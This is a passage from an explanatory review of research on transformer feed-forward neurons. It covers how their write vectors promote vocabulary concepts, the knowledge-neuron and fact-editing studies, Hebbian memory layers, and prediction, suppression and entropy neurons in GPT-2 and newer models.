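Because the matching test was strict, it left open whether write vectors have a recognisable meaning at all. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for themes in the promoted tokens alone, without the contexts. They sampled ten write vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each vector, an annotator read the 30 highest-scoring tokens and described every concept that at least four of them shared. One GPT-2 vector promoted *coffee*, *tea*,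 *soda* and *sushi*, and another promoted *which*, *whose* and *whom*. For comparison, the annotators also read the top tokens of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fit a concept, write vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Top tokens that fit a concept, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Concepts per write vector | 1.5 | 1.1 |
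| Concepts per random vector | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The percentages are shares of tokens, not vectors. A figure of 55% could mean that every vector had 16 or 17 related tokens among its top 30, or that about half the vectors had 30 and the rest had none, so the averages don't show how many write vectors had no concept.

A determined reader can indeed find themes in noise, since the random vectors yielded about one concept for every two vectors. But in the Wikipedia model, whose vocabulary contains many personal and place names, these chance themes all consisted of names. In GPT-2, annotators assigned 4% of the random vectors' tokens to a semantic concept, compared with 24.9% for real write vectors. So if a write vector promotes a list of drinks, that theme is unlikely to be a coincidence.

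The vectors were harder to interpret once they were added together. When annotators looked at the summed output of a whole layer and ignored lists of common words and punctuation, only 19.7% of the top tokens fitted a concept in the Wikipedia model, and 11.8% in GPT-2.

Geva and colleagues then forced some neurons on to test whether the themes predicted behaviour. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they picked ten write vectors that promoted polite or cautious words, such as *thanks* or *safely*. They set the corresponding neurons' activations to 3, which is high for this model, while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit abuse. The share of continuations that an automatic tool rated toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Activating ten vectors chosen only because the tool scored them as harmless lowered the share to just 52.7%, so a coherent theme made a difference. Forcing the neurons on also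 made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3).

This result supports the output-side descriptions, because the tokens on the list predicted what the vector would do. It doesn't test the input side, because the experimenters held the neurons on regardless of the text. It therefore can't show whether a "thanks" neuron normally fires in contexts that call for thanks.

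They also examined how tokens gain and lose first place as the layers add to the stream. Tokens usually rose to the top because a few strongly active neurons promoted them. The most active neurons gave tokens that lost first place scores near zero on average, so those tokens fell mainly because others overtook them. In the last few layers, however, neurons strongly suppressed tokens as well as promoting them. If this holds more widely, a network has only a limited way to remove tokens that a mixed neuron has promoted in the wrong context, at least before its final layers.

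### Several patterns and one concept

Together, the two studies suggest that many neurons that look polysemantic could each be promoting the same continuation after several different patterns. A key matches 3.6 patterns on average, while a value promotes one concept or slightly more. Different patterns can lead to the same word, as "owing in large" and "the villagers took" both lead to *part*. The toy neuron similarly promoted *jam* after both *traffic* and *strawberry*.

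But nobody in these studies counted patterns and concepts for the same neurons. Both counts also err in the account's favour. Annotators could label the same prefixes twice, and they credited the *press* neuron with two patterns, "ends with the word *press*" and "related to news", although the first covers nearly all its prefixes. So 3.6 patterns may represent fewer unrelated contexts. For the outputs, annotators had to find themes in isolated words and word fragments, and they left 45% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 63% in GPT-2 without a concept. Geva and colleagues believed that this underestimated the number of concepts. If the remaining tokens contained a second concept, a neuron counted as having one output would actually have a mixed one.

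The low agreement in the early layers is a more serious difficulty. If a neuron's contexts belong together because they need the same next token, the tokens it promotes should come next, but in layers 1 to 10 they almost never did. In 2020 the researchers suggested that early layers might represent words differently from late ones, so that the unembedding matrix would give meaningless results there. That explanation is incomplete. In their 2022 study, annotators could assign 40–70% of the top tokens to concepts in every layer of the same Wikipedia model, so many early write vectors have a recognizable theme but don't predict the next token.

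These neurons may instead add information about the topic, which later layers use in choosing a word. A neuron that fires on military prefixes and promotes a range of military terms would be useful in this way even if none of those terms came next. Its important effect would then be on later neurons and attention heads, and neither study measured that effect. The direct evidence for a shared next token comes from a minority of neurons in the top six of 16 layers.

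In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied the key-value view to newer models, including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. One of the researchers read the ten passages that most strongly activated each of 50 random neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Six neurons responded to surface patterns, eight responded to concepts, and 36 had no clear pattern. Sparse autoencoder features were about as hard to interpret, with 35 of 50 showing no clear pattern.

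That is far from finding a pattern in every neuron. But this exercise required a clear overall pattern, a stricter standard than three prefixes out of 25, and it ignored the negative activations of the gated neurons in newer models. Ye and colleagues also used an automatic score, in which a language model summarises a neuron's contexts and then predicts where else the neuron will fire. The neurons scored 0.71 and the SAE features 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.68, so by this measure a trained model's neurons were barely easier to describe than an untrained one's.

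### Neurons said to hold facts

If neurons are memory cells, some of them might store facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for such neurons in BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The version they tested has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their dataset had 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, with an average of between eight and nine wordings per relation.

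For each question, they gave every neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of *Dublin* when the neuron has activation *a* and everything else in the layer stays the same. The score is

*a* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(*αa*) d*α*

where *P*′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. In practice, the researchers raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the changes. Since only one neuron varies, the integral works out as *P*(*a*) − *P*(0), the amount of probability that would be lost by setting the neuron to zero. So the score is an estimate of what ablation would do.

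They then kept neurons whose score was at least a fifth of the highest score for that question, and discarded those that did not appear in most of the wordings. The second step was meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word rather than to the fact. An average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact remained. This number is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores a fact, because the researchers had adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five.

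Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. A drop was expected from zeroing, because the selection method tended to pick neurons with a large ablation effect. The more informative comparison is with neurons that Dai and colleagues chose simply because they fired strongly on the questions. Zeroing these lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling their activations also lowered it slightly. So the neurons most active on a question were mostly not the ones that affected the answer.

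To test which new text activates knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact (with the answer hidden) and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first part. For Ireland, the sentences with the highest activation described Dublin as the capital, while those with the lowest recommended it to tourists. Dai and colleagues took this as a sign that the neurons respond to the relation and not merely to the two names. But only the sentences with the highest activation contained the word *capital*, so a neuron that responded to certain word combinations would produce the same ranking.

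Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. A neuron has only one write vector. If it makes *Dublin* more likely in a question about Ireland and *Paris* more likely in a question about France, its vector presumably promotes both, and perhaps capitals in general. Other components must then determine which capital the model outputs. This would be a modest shared output effect, but it would be wrong to say that the neuron holds the fact about Ireland.

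Dai and colleagues also edited facts by changing write vectors. They subtracted the old answer's vector from the write vector of each of a fact's knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer then came first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. Adding the new answer's vector to any neuron that fires on the question will make that neuron promote the new answer, whatever it did before. Most random neurons don't fire on the question, so editing them has little effect. The difference may therefore reflect which neurons were active rather than where the fact was stored. A fairer comparison would have edited neurons that fire strongly on the question but had contributed little to the old answer.

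### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search to grammar rather than facts. They gave BERT sentences in which *this*, *that*, *these* or *those* has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses", and looked for neurons that contributed to the right choice. The search found one neuron in the upper layers for the plural and another for the singular. It identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with *these* or *those*, and never for a singular pair. It identified the singular neuron for 93% of pairs with *this* and 75% of pairs with *that*. By Dai and colleagues' measures, these neurons were as concentrated as the ones for facts, and they were in the same layers.

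The plural neuron's effect matched common usage more closely than it matched grammatical rules. When Niu and colleagues set the neuron to zero, *these* and *those* became less likely before plural nouns, and so did *several*, *various*, *both* and *two*, which had not been used to find the neuron. This is as expected if the neuron represents grammatical number. But *scattered* also became significantly less likely, and English grammar allows it with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", although people use it mostly with plural ones. Other words with only a statistical preference for singular or plural shifted in the same way, though less.

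Zeroing the neurons changed many probabilities but reversed the model's choice between the right and the wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite tests in which knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that these don't amount to knowledge.

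They also examined ROME, a later editing method that changes a feed-forward layer's weights instead of single activations. It produced the new answer far more often, with success rates above 96% on their tests. But the change often failed to carry over to equivalent statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL to answer that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with *Italy*. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

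A key-value pair works in one direction. If the read weights match "capital of Canada" and the write vector promotes *Rome*, nothing in that pair would produce *Canada* from *Rome*. A lookup table would therefore also fail to reverse the statement, so this failure counts only against calling the table's contents knowledge. The toothache case is harder to reconcile with the memory picture, because a memory for facts about dentists should have a key that matches both wordings.

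Despite the critique, the plural neuron is still a fairly good example of a shared output effect. It contributes in sentences about horses, students or any other plural noun, and in all of them it promotes words that tend to go with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues refute only the label. An annotator who called it "the rule of agreement" would wrongly predict no change for *scattered*, whereas "words that usually accompany plurals" predicts the drop. A better label is harder to find for the neurons attributed to facts, because no comparable list of promoted words exists for them.

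Researchers have nevertheless kept looking for knowledge neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) applies a refined version of the search to models that handle pictures and text. It checks that suppressing the selected neurons removes the target knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact. Such tests can show that the neurons matter for a particular answer, but not that the answer is stored only in them.

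### Storing facts across a whole layer

One way to test whether facts need their own neurons is to build a layer that stores facts and examine its neurons. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for building such a layer without training. They treat a fact as a link from a key vector (France) to a value vector (Paris), and count it as stored if the layer's output for that key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other. They note in their blog post *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) that a language model scores the next token in a similar way.

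The layer has gated neurons without the Swish function, so each activation is simply the product of two readings, (*g* · *x*) × (*v* · *x*). The formula draws both sets of read weights at random. It then sets each neuron's write vector as follows:

*w* = the sum, over all facts, of (the neuron's activation on that fact's key) × (that fact's value vector)

Every neuron therefore writes a mixture of all the answers, with more weight on the facts whose keys activate it strongly. The name "Hebbian" comes from an old idea that the brain learns by strengthening connections between units that are active together.

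A small example with convenient activations shows how a precise answer can come out of such mixtures. Suppose that four neurons store three capitals:

| Neuron | Activation on Ireland | On France | On Italy | Write vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | *Dublin* + *Paris* + *Rome* |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | *Dublin* − *Paris* + *Rome* |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | *Dublin* + *Paris* − *Rome* |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | *Dublin* − *Paris* − *Rome* |

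For Ireland, the layer adds the four write vectors. *Paris* and *Rome* cancel, leaving 4 × *Dublin*. For France, it adds the first and third vectors and subtracts the other two, leaving 4 × *Paris*. The layer's answer for Ireland is exact even though no single neuron holds that fact.

With random read weights the wrong answers cancel only approximately. Garcia and colleagues call what remains "cross-talk" and show how it depends on the size of the layer. If the keys and values point in random directions, the lead of the right answer over its closest rival is at least

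1 − *C* × √(*F* log *F* / (*m* × *d*))

where *F* is the number of facts, *m* the number of neurons, *d* the length of the residual stream and *C* a constant. The lead stays positive as long as *m* × *d*, which is proportional to the number of weights, grows in step with *F* log *F*.

No method can do fundamentally better. If each of *F* keys can have any of *F* values, there are *F* to the power *F* possible sets of facts, so specifying one takes *F* × log₂ *F* bits. Giving each fact its own neuron uses far more weights than necessary, because each neuron has several weight vectors of length *d*. For a million facts and a stream of 4,096 numbers, log₂ *F* is about 20, so a neuron per fact would take around 200 times as many weights, ignoring constant factors. Earlier studies that Garcia and colleagues cite found that trained language models store facts at close to the optimal rate. If so,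 those models can't be using one neuron per fact.

Distributed storage would also explain many of the findings from the search for knowledge neurons. In the toy layer, setting neuron 2 to zero changes the output for Ireland from 4 × *Dublin* to 3 × *Dublin* + *Paris* − *Rome*. *Dublin* is still the top answer, but its lead over the next one falls from 4 to 2. In a large layer with random read weights, a few neurons will happen to fire much more strongly than the rest on any given key, and an attribution method will pick them out. Suppressing them will lower the probability of the answer, usually without changing it, even though each of them also contributes to a great many other facts. The same measured effect could therefore occur whether a fact is stored in four neurons or spread over thousands.

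Such a layer is the worst case for describing a single neuron. The neuron's read weights are random, so the contexts that activate it share no property, and the tokens it promotes share one only by accident. In the toy example, the choice of facts is the reason a logit lens on neuron 1 would show three capital cities, which an annotator would reasonably record as a theme. If the layer had instead stored the capital of Ireland, the composer of *Tosca* and the chemical symbol for gold, the same rule would have produced a vector promoting *Dublin*, *Puccini* and *Au*. The neuron would promote all three whenever it fired, and other neurons in the layer would cancel the two that didn't belong.

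Garcia and colleagues put their layers into transformers with a single block, where an attention layer has to find the key in a longer text and passes it on with some noise. The layers still worked as long as the right answer had a clear lead over the others. In a made-up task about books and who wrote them, the researchers edited facts by replacing the whole feed-forward layer with a new one, using layers they had trained rather than constructed. With 10% of the facts changed, this method scored 0.999 on a combined measure of changing the right facts and leaving the others unchanged. The best existing editing method scored 0.550.

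None of this shows that trained language models use the same scheme. One of the theorems proves that any feed-forward layer with enough varied inputs is equivalent to a Hebbian memory after a suitable rescaling, but this holds whether or not the layer has a neuron for every fact, so it can't show which kind a trained model has. Training also improves on random read weights. Layers trained by the usual method needed only a sixth to a tenth as many weights as the best constructed layers. Only studies of trained models, such as the 2026 work tracing fact recall in Llama, can settle how much individual neurons contribute to recall in those models.

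The construction also applies to arbitrary associations. It has to be able to store any assignment of values to keys, so it can't exploit regularities. Capitals are close to arbitrary, since knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help in naming the capital of Ireland. Grammatical number is more regular, because the same increase in the probability of plural words is correct before thousands of different nouns, and a single neuron is enough to provide it. A trained network could therefore have a plural neuron and, in the same layer, spread its capitals over neurons that have no individual meaning.

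## Neurons in GPT-2 that raise or lower the probability of particular words

BERT's plural neuron promotes a group of words, but some neurons in GPT-2 have much narrower effects. The best-known one mainly promotes a single token, *an*. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, but several findings about it also hold in newer models, so they are of more than historical interest.

### A neuron that promotes *an*

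English uses *an* before a vowel sound, but a language model has to choose between *a* and *an* before it outputs the next word. In *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes this choice. Their prompt had a sentence about picking a pear, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model assigned a 64% probability to *an*. When they replaced *apple* with *lemon*, it preferred *a*.

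They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the lemon prompt, setting one neuron at a time to its value from the apple prompt. Restoring neuron 892 in layer 31 (of 36) recovered 50% of the difference between the two prompts in how strongly the model favoured *an* over *a*. Restoring the whole layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons made no net contribution. Miller and Neo did not ablate the neuron, so their experiment shows that it can restore much of the preference for *an*, but not that the preference depends on it.

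A single prompt doesn't show what the neuron does elsewhere, so they also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often *an* was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The tokens that activated the neuron most came directly before *an*. Its write vector had a larger dot product with *an* than any other neuron's. The neuron also promoted *An* and the version of *an* without a leading space, which can be part of a longer word.

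One could describe the situation this neuron responds to as "the next word starts with a vowel", but that word doesn't exist yet, so the neuron can only respond to the model's current prediction. It might detect that the model is predicting a word like *apple*, or that the model already favors *an*. In reply to a reader, Miller and Neo reported that the neuron's read weights also point towards *an*, though less strongly than its write vector does. They concluded that it is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron. If so, the situation is "*an* is likely here", the action is "make *an* likelier", and earlier layers have mostly dealt with the vowel. A good test would be a passage ending in "I picked some", where *apples* may follow but *an* can't. The neuron should fire there if it detects an upcoming vowel, but not if it boosts an existing preference for *an*.

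Other neurons of this kind show that different situations can lead to the same output. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, took neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open research models) whose write vectors strongly favoured one token. They then looked for the attention heads (the parallel components of each attention layer) that activated each neuron. For a neuron that promotes *number*, one head helped activate it in passages about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another in passages about identification, such as "passport number". When they set a head's output to zero, the token's probability fell more in the passages where that head had helped activate the neuron, although the changes were small.

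This resembles the toy neuron that promoted *jam* after both *traffic* and *strawberry*. But Neo and colleagues selected neurons because they closely matched one token, so we can't tell from their examples how common the pattern is. They also had GPT-4 describe when each head contributes and then use the description to classify new passages. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so most of the heads were hard to describe.

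### Describing a write vector with four numbers

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, wanted to classify every neuron instead of searching for one token at a time. They applied the logit lens to each write vector, which gives one number *z* per token: the neuron's direct effect on that token's logit at an activation of 1. They then summarised these tens of thousands of numbers with standard statistics:

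mean: *μ* = the average of *z*

variance: *σ*² = the average of (*z* − *μ*)²

skew = the average of ((*z* − *μ*) / *σ*)³

kurtosis = the average of ((*z* − *μ*) / *σ*)⁴

The mean doesn't matter for the prediction, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The variance measures how much the effects differ between tokens. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens receive far larger effects than the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether those large effects are mostly increases or decreases. A random write vector produces roughly a bell curve, which has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

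The table gives the results for three invented neurons and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

| Effect of the neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | +9.8 | 98 | prediction |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 | suppression |
| Raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | partition |

A prediction neuron raises the probability of a small set of tokens and has little effect on most others, so its effects across the vocabulary have high kurtosis and positive skew. One in GPT-2 Medium promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron's effects have high kurtosis and negative skew. For example, one lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron's effects have high variance and divide the vocabulary into two groups. One such neuron raises the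 probability of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the probability of those that don't.

None of these statistics depends on what the tokens mean, so a neuron that promoted only *lights* and *yoghurt* would have extremely high kurtosis and count as a prediction neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tested several hundred properties of tokens, such as "contains a digit", and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's effects each property explained. A property that picked out exactly the ten raised tokens in the first row of the table would explain all of it. For many neurons they found a property that fitted very well.

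Prediction neurons became increasingly common after the middle of the network. Near the end, suppression neurons suddenly became much more numerous. The pattern was almost the same in five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights.

### Neurons that recur when training is repeated

Gurnee and colleagues used those five versions to test whether training produces the same neurons each time. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activation rose and fell most closely with it, measured by correlation (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship).

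Among 98,304 candidate neurons, some will correlate fairly well with a given neuron by chance. To set a baseline, they applied a random rotation to the activations within each layer and searched for the best match again. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, passed. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 has no principled basis, and the result depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on GPT-2 Small with a slightly different definition. Late in training, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. They also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's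 predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. That would mean the model hardly needs about 95% of its neurons, so they probably zeroed fewer of the others than their description suggests.

The search for universal neurons matched neurons only by when they fire. Yet almost all the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. At least in those layers, neurons with a reproducible firing pattern also tend to have a recognisable effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues compare such neurons to motor neurons in the brain, because they are easier to understand as carrying out an action than as representing a feature of the input.

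It was much clearer what made the universal neurons in the first layers fire. Many fired for one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that fired most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Others depended on the previous token or the position in the text. These neurons' effect on the output is much less clear.

These findings concern at most 5% of neurons. The rest are not necessarily arbitrary mixtures, because two training runs could distribute the same functions across their neurons differently.

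### Suppressing a word where it is likely

Top-activating examples can be misleading for suppression neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron that suppresses years fires far more often when the next token is a year, such as *1970*. Someone who read only those passages would conclude that the neuron predicts years, when it actually makes them less likely. "A year may come next" correctly describes the situation but leaves out the neuron's effect.

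Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain. The model has many neurons that promote years and many that suppress them, and each may respond to somewhat different evidence. Combining them could give a better estimate than any one neuron, much as averaging several forecasts does. This would also explain why the suppression neurons come last, since they could correct for earlier neurons raising the probability of a year too much. The evidence for this hypothesis is limited to where the neurons are and when they fire.

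### Neurons that change the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has among the largest weights in the model, but the smallest variance in its effects on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so this neuron presumably does something useful. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron, after the measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over tokens.

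The neuron acts through a step just before the unembedding matrix, where the model subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix barely responds to, the standard deviation goes up and every logit shrinks. This makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens. For example, if only two tokens are possible and their logits are 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. If the neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2 and 1 and that probability falls to 73%.

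Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-2 Small in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They set a neuron's activation to its average value, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. These neurons wrote almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, where the unembedding matrix has almost no effect.

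One of the six neurons fires when a passage repeats itself, which is when the model tends to be most confident. When Stolfo and colleagues kept its activation from rising during the repeat, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but makes confident errors less severe. The passages that activate it may have no topic in common, but they share an input property (repetition) and an output effect (lower confidence), neither of which would appear in a list of the tokens it promotes.

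Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. A list of such a neuron's top tokens would look like unrelated common or rare words, although the neuron systematically adjusts the logits of the whole vocabulary by frequency.

### Neurons that write what they read

Miller and Neo's neuron reads roughly the same direction that it writes. Gerstner and Schütze sorted gated neurons into six classes by comparing these directions (*g* is the gate weights, *v* the other read weights and *w* the write vector):

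| Cosine of *v* and *w* | *g* lies along *w* (in either direction) | *g* points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron weakens it. Neurons in the conditional classes do this only if the gate also detects something else. For example, a neuron might strengthen an existing prediction of *review* only if the model also predicts a verb. In a proportional change neuron, the gate detects the direction that the neuron writes, and *v* determines whether the neuron strengthens or weakens it. Orthogonal output neurons write in a direction that neither set of read weights detects.

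In Llama-3.2-3B, conditional enrichment accounts for more than 80% of the neurons that write along a direction they read. In all twelve models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the last few layers tend towards depletion. In GPT-2, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found the neurons that write against what they read mostly in the first quarter of the network.

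An enrichment neuron's input-side and output-side descriptions are nearly the same, so there is little point in asking whether it encodes a situation or an action. For a depletion neuron, the two descriptions refer to the same thing but with opposite signs, as with the suppression of years. The descriptions rarely match exactly, though, because the cosines are almost never close to 1. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that many of these neurons add related information, such as *Dublin* where the stream contains *Ireland*.

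A low cosine is weaker evidence than a high one, because directions at right angles can still have related meanings. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Many gated neurons seem to use this to detect one concept in two ways, with *g* and *v* each responding to a different aspect of it. One neuron in OLMo-7B is classed as orthogonal output even though its output is related to its input. It fires when the model predicts words such as *here* or *therein*, and it promotes *there*.

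Gerstner and Schütze chose their detailed examples from neurons with unusually high kurtosis, all of them in the last few layers. They warn that these interpretations may not apply to polysemantic neurons or to earlier layers.

### What holds in newer models

The arrangement of prediction and suppression neurons is the best-replicated of these findings. Gurnee and colleagues found it in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports the same arrangement in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, mostly have such neurons in the final layers, which run only once. One exception, Ouro, also has them in the repeated block. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Llama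 2 7B and Gemma 2B as well. The evidence on universal neurons is much narrower, because gathering it requires training the same model several times, and both studies used models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

The labels need more care in gated models, where activations can be strongly negative, unlike in GPT-2. One of Gerstner and Schütze's example neurons promotes *when* if its activation is negative and suppresses it otherwise, so a label based only on the write vector can't be right in both cases.

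Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, used kurtosis to break neurons' weight vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into directions they called "channels". Their method looks for a direction that is close to a neuron's weight vector but has higher kurtosis, hides the tokens that stand out in it, and searches again. They ran 50 searches for each weight vector.

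On the input side, they removed one channel from the gate weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on the texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed on other texts. This result is partly built in, because they had assigned each text to the channel that best matched the residual stream. On the output side, they removed a channel from the write vector and had the model put the vector into words. The channel's tokens became 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them somewhat more frequent.

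Avrahamy and colleagues point out that a text may match only one of a neuron's input channels, but the neuron writes all its output channels at once whenever it fires. If those channels are unrelated, the neuron affects unrelated tokens together, like the one that promoted *lights* and *yoghurt*. Their test read the write vector in isolation, so it doesn't show how much the unwanted tokens matter in ordinary text. The researchers also chose the number of channels, so having 50 channels doesn't mean that a neuron has 50 functions.

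### Why weights say little about early layers

All these statistics rely on the logit lens, which ignores a neuron's effects through later layers. This makes little difference in the last layer, except for entropy neurons, which act through the normalisation that follows. In early layers, the logit lens can miss nearly all of a neuron's important effects.

When neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium fires, a particular attention head in layer 5 attends more to the first token of the text. Heads generally output very little from that token. For the median head, the output is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens. The neuron therefore reduces the head's output. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by deleting the neuron's contribution from that head's input and measuring how the head's attention and output changed. The effect depends on how the neuron's write vector interacts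 with the head's weights, which the unembedding matrix doesn't contain.

The scarcity of prediction neurons in the first half of the network is therefore ambiguous. Their low kurtosis could mean that early neurons have arbitrary mixtures of effects, or that each has one clear effect on later neurons and heads. Lad and colleagues found that the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction in the early-middle layers, although other studies locate the recall of facts there. So the vocabulary is probably the wrong thing to compare these neurons with. The Jacobian lens, a newer method, addresses this problem by taking the later layers into account.

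Even in late layers, a write vector doesn't show when a neuron fires or whether other neurons cancel its contribution. Miller and Neo searched GPT-2 Large for the neuron that best matched *though* and found one in layer 28, but its activation was a poor indicator of whether the model would predict that word. Its top-activating examples showed that this was because the neuron also promotes *however*.

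## Features in a one-layer language model: input detectors or output directions?

The logit lens ignores the effects of later layers, but a one-layer transformer has none. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic chose such a model for *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), partly because they could easily calculate each unit's effect on the logits. The paper did much to shift attention from neurons to SAE features. It also described a language-model counterpart to the cat-and-car neuron: a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website).

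### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

The model has one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of varied text, recorded the neurons' activations at 8 billion positions, and trained SAEs of several sizes to reconstruct those activations. The SAE they studied most closely has 4,096 features. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the feed-forward layer provides.

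One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature raises the logits of tokens that spell Arabic characters, and subtracting it from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed the feature, because its direction has sizeable entries for 27 neurons, and Arabic appeared only once across the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons.

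To compare features with neurons more generally, one of the researchers rated 162 of them without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest ones, along with the tokens that each unit promoted. A confident, specific interpretation that fitted both the contexts and the promoted tokens could earn up to 14 points. Bricken and colleagues scored features separately at each level of activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not come up with any interpretation.

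Because the rater could see the promoted tokens, these zeros are evidence about outputs as well as inputs. If a typical neuron's contexts had all made the same few words likely to come next, the rater should often have noticed this in the list of promoted tokens. The evidence is limited because the only rater was also an author, and a shared effect on something inconspicuous, such as line breaks, would be easy to miss. The model also had only 512 neurons to predict code, scientific papers and many languages, so its neurons are probably more mixed than those in the much larger models that later audits examined.

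An automated test gave a similar result. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe each unit from its contexts and a few of the tokens it affected most. Claude then used the description to judge whether the unit would promote other tokens, half of which the unit did promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

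### Did anyone check the neuron's output?

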